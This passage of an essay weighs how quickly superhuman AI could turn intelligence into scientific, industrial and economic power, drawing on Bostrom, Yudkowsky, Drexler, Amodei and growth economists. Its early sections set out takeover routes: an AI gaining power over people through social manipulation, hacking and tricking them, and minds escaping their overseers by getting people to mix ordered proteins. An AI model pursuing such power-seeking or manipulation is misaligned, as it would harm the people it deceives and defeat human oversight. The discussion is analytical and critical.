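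Like Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, this one shows that intelligence can matter enormously, but not how quickly. A machine could start with all the knowledge that people took so long to accumulate, but it might still have to do slow work in the world to add to it. Human control also has large gaps. Although microbes cannot think, people have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest.

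Bostrom tried to say more exactly how intelligence would turn into power. He listed six tasks and called vastly superhuman skill at any of them a "cognitive superpower":

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition;
- social manipulation;
- hacking;
- technology research;
- economic productivity, or doing intellectual work that earns money.

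A system that excelled at the first task could use that skill to become good at the others. The first four mostly involve computers and people, so an AI might need no new laboratory science for them. It could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or tricking them, much as dictators get most of their power from the people who obey them. An AI might therefore gain power over people well before it gained much new power over matter. But naming a superpower doesn't show that a machine can have it. Nobody knows, for example, how much more persuasive a machine could be than the best human.

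### What a falling apple can teach

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from very little evidence. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and after about a month and a half humanity has received a grid of some four million bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. The grids are frames of a video from another universe, and by the third, physicists have largely worked out how things move there. The senders are slow and rather stupid, and humanity eventually outwits them.

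Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but thinks that limit is far above what humans achieve.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, argues that the first few frames of a video might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate, but the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, yet two apples on camera fall side by side without visibly moving closer, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than a neighbouring apple pulls on it. To measure such an attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with heavy lead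 balls and shield it from drafts. The physicist also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

Defenders can answer that the basic laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, so a perfect reasoner would have more than enough data. But the reasoner would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera and that an unseen planet lay beneath the apple, and simpler, wrong explanations would fit the same images. Yudkowsky claimed only that the right theory would be among the reasoner's hypotheses, whereas an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is true.

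This matters less for today's AI, which learns physics from textbooks, but it still matters where nobody has made the right measurements yet, as in much of biology.

The humans in the story also think about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens. They escape the aliens' control in three alien days, which last half a billion years for the humans. Current AI systems read and write perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as people. At a hundred times human speed, one mind could do 300 days of thinking in three days. Millions of copies could think in parallel, but they would still have less than a year to learn from their mistakes.

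### Building things molecule by molecule

The humans in *That Alien Message* gain control of the aliens' world by ordering proteins from laboratories and persuading someone to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines. Yudkowsky took this method from Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler proposed that a machine could hold a reactive molecule on the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot on a growing object, where it would form a bond. By repeating this, the machine could build a hard, diamond-like solid with nearly every atom in its planned place. He worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992), and later proposed desktop factories with fixed production lines instead of free-roaming assemblers.

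Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, set out his objections in Scientific American in 2001. A machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to build about an ounce of material. Smalley recognised that machines could get around this by first copying themselves, since sixty doublings turn one machine into more than a billion billion. He thought two other problems were fatal:

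- **Fat fingers.** To control a reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many arms, which are themselves made of atoms.
- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms would bond to the arm that carried them, so the machine could not let go of them where it wanted.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed arms that pick up single atoms. His machines would position whole molecules and let ordinary chemical forces make the bonds. He pointed out that the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell, already assembles molecules in a programmed order without such arms.

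In 2003, Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley in which Smalley raised a different objection. He argued that if Drexler's molecular machines worked like enzymes and ribosomes, they would need water, and that nothing that works in water could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that chemists run many reactions without water and that his factories would too. Smalley replied that pressing two molecules together does not guarantee the desired reaction, and he accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

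Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a method that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley was right to ask which tools would perform which reactions, and Drexler answered mostly with calculations. In 1999 two physicists at Cornell had used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. This demonstrated the basic operation, but only one bond at a time and at about -260°C. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be. It recommended experiments, but nobody has built a factory of this kind since.

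Superintelligence might help more here than in medicine. Drexler chose stiff, simple structures because engineers can calculate how they will behave, whereas nobody designed living cells to be easy to understand. If design is the main obstacle, a fast-thinking machine could remove much of it. Somebody would still have to build the first tools with today's clumsy ones and find out what the calculations had missed. The protein route has become more plausible now that DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, which suggests that even a clever program may need a lot of data.

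### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked the mail-order-protein scenario in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He imagined a machine smarter than any human appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in 2045, and argued that "not much" would happen the next day. He used "thinkism" to describe the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he considered a mistake.

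Kelly's main example is ageing. He argued that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading everything ever published, because the necessary facts are not in the literature. Researchers have to do experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version, he added that the most imaginative or persistent researchers often succeed where the smartest ones fail.

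Published research may still contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson found that some papers described the effects of fish oil on blood, while others described the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, which makes the fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. A machine that had read all the literature might find thousands of such connections, though somebody would still have to test them.

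A reader of Kelly's essay objected that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models, so a machine could experiment by thinking. Kelly had anticipated this and replied that people must still check the models against reality, which they can do only as fast as real events unfold. But once they have checked a model, it can replace many later experiments. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons since 1992 without exploding one, partly by simulating them. Those simulations rely on data from more than a thousand earlier tests, and no comparable data exist for the human body.

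Kelly's argument refutes the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in a week. But he also told readers not to worry about the singularity in their lifetimes, which does not follow. He accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and a lifetime is long enough for many experiments.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, treated this dispute as a question of degree in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. This applies the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding one more unit of something while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

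He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought five things would limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, so better theorists might not help much.
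- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems stay hard to predict even with far more computing power.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back inventions that work, as happened with nuclear power.
- **The laws of physics.**

Amodei rejected the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejected the idea that it would add very little. He expected intelligence to find ways around most limits other than physical law over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He could not show how fast this would happen, and someone more optimistic can fairly ask how he knows that an intelligence far above ours would not find shortcuts he has missed.

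In biology, he expected powerful AI to bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of its arrival. He estimated that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence was that a few researchers make a large share of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

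That delay was partly due to a lack of data, not just a lack of intelligence. Researchers recognised CRISPR as a defence against viruses only after 2005, when they noticed that parts of it matched virus DNA. Biologists had by then sequenced enough viruses to make the comparison possible, and even a genius in 1990 would have lacked most of that data.

Amodei was open to the idea that a thousand years of progress could happen in five to ten years, but very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, although both mean progress at least a hundred times as fast as normal. The shorter period is harder because laboratories can run more experiments at once but can't finish a two-year experiment in six months.

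### A drug against ageing, stage by stage

A drug meant to slow human ageing shows how these delays add up.

| Stage | What could run at machine speed | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reading the literature, comparing theories | New measurements on cells, for days or weeks |
| Designing a compound | Designing and ranking millions of molecules | Making the best ones and testing them on cells, for weeks per round |
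| Testing in animals | Planning, analysing results | Mice, which live for two to three years |
| Safety in people | Planning, monitoring | Volunteers, for about a year |
| Effect in people | Finding volunteers, analysing results | Several years to see fewer deaths, decades to see longer lives |
| Approval and use | Writing and checking documents | Officials, factories, doctors and patients |

If an AI found a compound in one day that might lengthen human life, researchers would still have to test it. They could shorten the mouse tests by starting with old mice, as they did with the immune-suppressing drug rapamycin, which in 2009 was shown to lengthen the lives of mice that were already about 600 days old. Rapamycin is therefore already a candidate for lengthening human life, but no trial has yet shown that it does.

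How long it takes to prove that a drug lowers the risk of dying depends partly on the number of volunteers. About 2 percent of people in their early seventies die each year. Suppose 20,000 of them join a trial, half take the drug, and it cuts their risk of dying by a fifth. After one year, about 160 of those who took it and 200 of the rest would have died, a gap that chance alone could produce. After five years, the totals would be about 775 and 960, a convincing difference. With 200,000 volunteers, one year could be enough if the drug worked at once, but a drug that slows ageing probably wouldn't work that quickly.

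If a drug needs two years of mouse studies, one year of safety tests and a five-year main trial, testing takes eight years. If finding a compound used to take another five years, an AI that found one instantly would make the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast. AI systems could develop twenty drugs at once, but the main trials would then need 400,000 volunteers.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved within about nine months. But those trials produced a clear result quickly because many unvaccinated volunteers caught COVID within weeks. A trial of a treatment for ageing could take much longer to show a benefit, because ageing takes decades.

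The best shortcut would be a blood test that showed within months whether a drug was slowing ageing. Amodei thinks such a measure may be the most important thing missing. He adds that drugs must not be able to improve the measure without slowing ageing. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but Pfizer stopped a large trial of it in 2006 because more patients died with the drug than without it. Researchers would likewise have to compare a test for ageing with actual deaths before trusting it, which would take at least one long trial.

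Amodei also predicted that human lifespan would double to 150, on the grounds that life expectancy had already nearly doubled in the twentieth century. As he partly conceded, that earlier rise came mostly from saving children, which raised the average age at death without slowing ageing. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. To add 75 years, it would have to cut the risk more than 600-fold. A drug that slowed ageing could add those years with a less extreme effect, but a 70-year-old who took it today would not turn 150 until the next century. Amodei admits in a footnote that people might achieve the doubling within the five to ten years he predicted without being able to tell.

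### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for results from the physical world. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even in mathematics, results can appear faster than they can be checked, as with the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet verified.

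ARIA, a British government funding agency, tested whether AI could also discover things by experiment. Its paper *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws quite unlike the real ones. A system called Albert, built from several AI agents, had up to 24 hours to propose theories and test them with simulated instruments. It found all five laws of the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5, but only two when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

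These experiments gave results almost at once, so the failures came from limits in reasoning rather than from having to wait for cells. Stronger models released since June may do better. But the scoring was generous, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts in each world and didn't penalise wrong laws. A laboratory that can't tell its correct theories from its mistakes has to test them all.

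In real biology, it is hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be sound either way, but if the group is right, it rested at least partly on years of human laboratory work, and we can infer little from it about how fast Claude could have made it alone.

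Drug developers report slower progress than the mathematicians. According to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (2026), Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. This counts against the tools Vertex tried, but not necessarily against later ones. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was more positive in January 2025, saying that AI was cutting drug discovery from years to months, though several further steps remained before patients could benefit (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*).

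### Amodei's promise of an "age of miracles"

Leiden was responding to a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*).

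His other statements that year were more cautious. At an Anthropic event on 30 June, he said that he did not expect AI to transform biology within two years but that it might in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. In a July interview reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he acknowledged that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. In August he wrote that it would "actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*.

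Amodei was vaguer about the timing in another recent video, saying "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly" (quoted in Torres's hostile essay *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that AI working with humans could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. He also called the results so far preliminary and said that experiments and clinical trials take time, according to Expansión's *La IA "te necesita"* (2026).

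These predictions differ. The timeline in the 2024 essay starts only when powerful AI exists, while the timeline in the November promise starts when it was made. Being able to cure a disease is also much less than eliminating it. Amodei often compares the future of cancer with the present state of smallpox and bubonic plague. Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease wasn't eradicated until 1980. Doctors have had antibiotics against plague since the 1940s, but people still catch it every year.

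David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that such a decade "would be amazing and I think it's not likely", because most of biology is still unmapped and trials in people take the longest. Both he and Amodei have commercial interests here. Ricks's objection is strong against the claim that four groups of diseases will vanish within ten years, because many treatments that reach patients in 2036 will have to enter trials in the next few years, but it is weaker against the claim that AI will make medicine advance several times as fast once it can do most of a biologist's work.

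### How slowly inventions spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays even after an invention works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and changes in how people and organisations work. They think these changes will take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

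Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures that show rapid adoption. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

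In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people in supposedly cautious professions, such as doctors and lawyers, had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions' approval. A more general reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could learn a company's procedures as a new employee does and help to change them, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower ones.

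Some uses of AI need hardly any adoption to have an effect. An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do damage without anyone adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, schools and government offices, and weakest for what a single laboratory, army or criminal could do with a powerful system.

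Later in 2025 the two sides published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached something like full human-level ability, and that a system with that ability would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do everything a human worker can.

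## Whether production would explode as well

If a machine could do everything a human worker can, a factory could make workers. Forecasts of explosive economic growth rely mostly on this possibility, and much less on how clever the machines are. The accelerating progress that Kurzweil predicts should make incomes grow faster too, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he is reluctant to forecast economic output from it. Some other forecasters expect growth barely above today's, while others expect the economy to double every year.

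### The loop that broke

Kremer described a loop in which more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. A company can still spend its profits on a second excavator, but the excavator is useless without a second driver. AI and robots would restore the loop because the company could also buy an automated driver, and the earnings from both excavators would help pay for a third and a fourth.

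Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how strong this loop would have to be. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. It now grows by about 3 percent a year. Their basic equation is:

Y = AK^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that companies can build, including AI workers. A copy of the whole economy, with all its factories and workers, should produce as much as the original, so doubling K should double output and β should be 1. But β may be lower, because nobody can build more land.

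Technology improves too, but slowly. Bloom's group found that the returns to research, r, are only about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25 percent. This is far too little for research to sustain an acceleration by itself. But if K doubles along with research, output rises by a factor of 2^β and then by another 25 percent, so it more than doubles whenever β is above 0.68. Each round of reinvestment then adds proportionally more than the last, and growth is hyperbolic.

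Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Assuming that the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, they put the cost of each worker at $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could grow by 30 percent a year. They admit that explosive growth looks unlikely at those hardware prices if the true figure for the brain is 10^16. Kurzweil's figure is twice that, which would raise the cost to $300,000 per worker. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would take about eleven years to fall back to $15,000. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

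Both arguments assume that AI can do nearly all work. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already modelled an economy in which machines take over one task after another. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the model, growth can explode if AI automates research, but it can stay modest even after machines have taken over almost every task, because the remaining tasks limit growth.

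Tom Davidson examined many such models in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. They warned against confidence in this figure because it relies on growth models used far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

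### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Davidson, both at Forethought, considered how quickly robots and factories could multiply. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories can copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the last stage, tiny machines of the kind Drexler imagined might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson also discussed the case for weekly doubling, and the natural resources that might limit it, on a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill (*When will AI transform the physical world?*).

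The third stage is the most speculative, because nobody has built such machines. Insects can reproduce in weeks, but robots would also have to build power stations. Even with rapid learning, weekly doubling would come only after many slower doublings. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the nineteenth would be the first to take less than a week. Before it began, the number of robots would already have grown about 260,000-fold. Growth on that scale is conceivable if the process starts with a few thousand robots, but not if it starts with the whole of today's industry.

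The yearly doubling in the second stage has better support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He used a method from von Neumann to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and chips did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as possible. He found that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

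Today's growth is so much slower than this because rich countries have little reason to build more factories than they can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Building the first robots would take longer, because the world has few machines for making them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. He expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors bid against each other for machinery and builders.

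His tables show what factories need when people run them. But those people also notice faults, improvise repairs and know things nobody has written down, and the tables can't show whether AI could do the same. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since industrial arms have been strong and precise for half a century and lacked only a competent operator. LeCun's point about self-driving cars suggests that the operator may be the hard part. Binder himself says current systems are not close to doing all the work humans can do.

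The optimistic estimates are also less independent than they look, because they share ties to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Binder works there, Davidson and Roodman worked there, and it paid for Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

### Cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. If pay rises in factories, concert halls have to raise pay too or lose their musicians, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it can also slow the growth of a whole economy.

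A hypothetical country has 100 workers, and its people want one hour of care with every unit of goods. Each worker can produce one unit of goods or one hour of care, so 50 make goods and 50 provide care. If machines make the goods workers ten times as productive, about nine people can make all the goods while the other 91 provide care, and the country gets about 91 of each, an increase of 82 percent. If goods workers became infinitely productive, practically everyone could provide care, but output would only double, to 100 of each. After that, output could grow no faster than people got better at care.

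Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two Stanford economists, apply this reasoning to AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. On that assumption, infinitely productive software would raise American output by only about 1 percent, because software is about 2 percent of the economy. Infinitely productive machines for half of all paid work, roughly the part people do at computers, would raise it by less than a fifth. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors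 as they had in the 1970s, though their users are not 100 million times as productive.

The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the other jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48 percent. In a similar model with σ = 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu let workers switch tasks, and automating 90 percent of tasks raises output a hundredfold. If nobody could switch, it would rise only tenfold. The hundredfold figure also requires an almost unlimited supply of AI workers, but they estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million.

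Binder also assumes that workers can move between tasks. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the last one. This is reasonable if the last task is carrying boxes, but not if it is surgery, which few of those workers could do.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. Their model builds on the finding that 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks that year. Automation contributed so much because machines improve faster than people. In the model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

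If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

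The results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated them. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and the numbers have since changed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes a version in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026), Bayesian Investor quotes growth of 13 percent by 2040 for the fast scenario.

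Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for. This timing is the central disagreement. Even their fast scenario is based on the pace of past decades, when engineers had to automate tasks more or less one by one. A single AI system that could learn most of the remaining jobs would remove many weak links at once. But if it could not learn the last few, its other skills might add little to production, as in the example of the country of 100 workers.

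### Energy, materials, regulation and demand

Cheap workers would still need land and energy. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much power from sunlight as people use, and towns and buildings cover only about 1.5 percent of its habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before either ran out, even if people used both no more efficiently than now. This is enough for explosive growth, but at Binder's speed it would not last long. If land and energy use doubled every year, buildings would cover all habitable land after six years, and energy use would match all the sunlight after ten. To grow for longer, the economy would have to use land and energy more efficiently or expand into space.

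Minerals look less restrictive. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of the output of Binder's robot economy, so even much higher extraction costs would hardly slow it. He expects cheap oil to run out after a few doublings, and an economy that gave up all fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. A shortage of machinery might matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even China, during its rapid catch-up, sustained growth of only about 10 percent a year and occasionally neared 15 percent.

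Governments could also stop the process by banning robots from some jobs or restricting the training of powerful AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out of the country until Parliament repealed the bans. Binder adds that any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. Still, England was trying to keep machines from others who wanted them, whereas governments that feared AI would be restraining themselves, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power, because the military advantage of AI would be so large.

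People might also run out of things to want. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in under four years. He expects companies and governments to keep reinvesting after that to stay ahead of their rivals. Production could then keep exploding without making ordinary people any richer. If people mainly wanted human company and care, the extra goods would add little to their lives, and economists might measure only modest growth even as factories covered the deserts.

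### Nordhaus's tests and today's growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an explosion. He used a model in which computers and software can replace labour fairly easily. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1.25. When σ is above 1, no task is indispensable, so ever cheaper machines take over a growing share of production. Growth then accelerates even though innovation never speeds up.

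If an economic singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be rising, owners of capital should be getting a larger share of income, and the stock of capital should be growing faster than output. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus tested six such predictions. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the trend ran opposite to four of them, including productivity growth, which was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports his conclusion that no economic singularity is likely before 2100.

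Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015, before modern language models, so his data provide little evidence about them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators based on his, but warns that even positive results on every indicator would not prove that an explosion was coming.

Signs against an explosion do not rule one out either, because the change might come quickly. Hanson observes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that each earlier shift to faster growth took less time than the economy had been taking to double. It now doubles about every fifteen years, so if the pattern held, a new shift could take less time than that. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, a world that will eventually automate everything and one that never will have practically the same growth for 75 years, so an economist could not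 use growth to tell them apart during that time.

AI has not yet visibly changed the long-run trend in American growth, which has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in only 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Fortune (2026) quotes economists who already see a productivity revival, including Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who points to American technology industries that produced more in late 2025 with fewer employees. Both accounts could be right, since technology companies may be among the first to benefit. But American labour productivity grew by less than 3 percent in 2025, and similar growth in the late 1990s did not lead to an explosion in production.

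Technology companies are investing as though they expect much more. The five largest American ones spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That figure reflects executives' expectations, which have been wrong before, as they were about fibre-optic cables around 2000. Even if executives are right this time, a 2.7-fold increase in one sector's productivity is far from an explosion in the whole economy.

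| Forecast | Main assumption | Growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, past 150 years | none | 2% a year | 35 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | automation continues as before | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario | all machines improve like computers | almost 10% by 2040 | 7 to 8 years |
| Bayesian Investor | earlier automation | at least 30% by 2040 | under 3 years |
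| Binder | robots do all work, and the economy reinvests as much as it can | 100% a year (physical output only) | 1 year |

Bayesian Investor and Binder base their forecasts on machines that don't exist yet, so today's 2 percent growth does not contradict them. It does count against Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, which they intended as an extreme case. In that scenario American growth was already 4.2 percent in 2020, and it passes 6 percent by 2030.

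## The limits set by physics and computation

Production that doubled every year would reach physical limits within a human lifetime. Most forecasts of explosive growth cover only the next decade or two, so they can leave these limits out. But assessing a claim of nearly boundless powers requires knowing how high the limits are and how soon fast growth would reach them.

### How soon growth would use up the Sun

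The earlier figure of 20 trillion for the ratio of the Sun's output to human energy use comes from dividing 3.8 × 10^26 watts by 19 trillion watts. The figure for human use includes the heat that power stations waste. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts human use at only 12 trillion watts, which raises the ratio to 33 trillion. The difference hardly matters because it is less than one doubling.

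If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor R is:

t = ln R / ln(1 + g)

If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it increases roughly tenfold every century and matches the Sun's total output after about 1,350 years. If it doubles every year, it reaches that level in 44 years, or 45 with Ord's figures.

Very little of this growth could happen on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and if they used as much energy as the planet absorbs from sunlight, its surface would warm by about fifty degrees Celsius.

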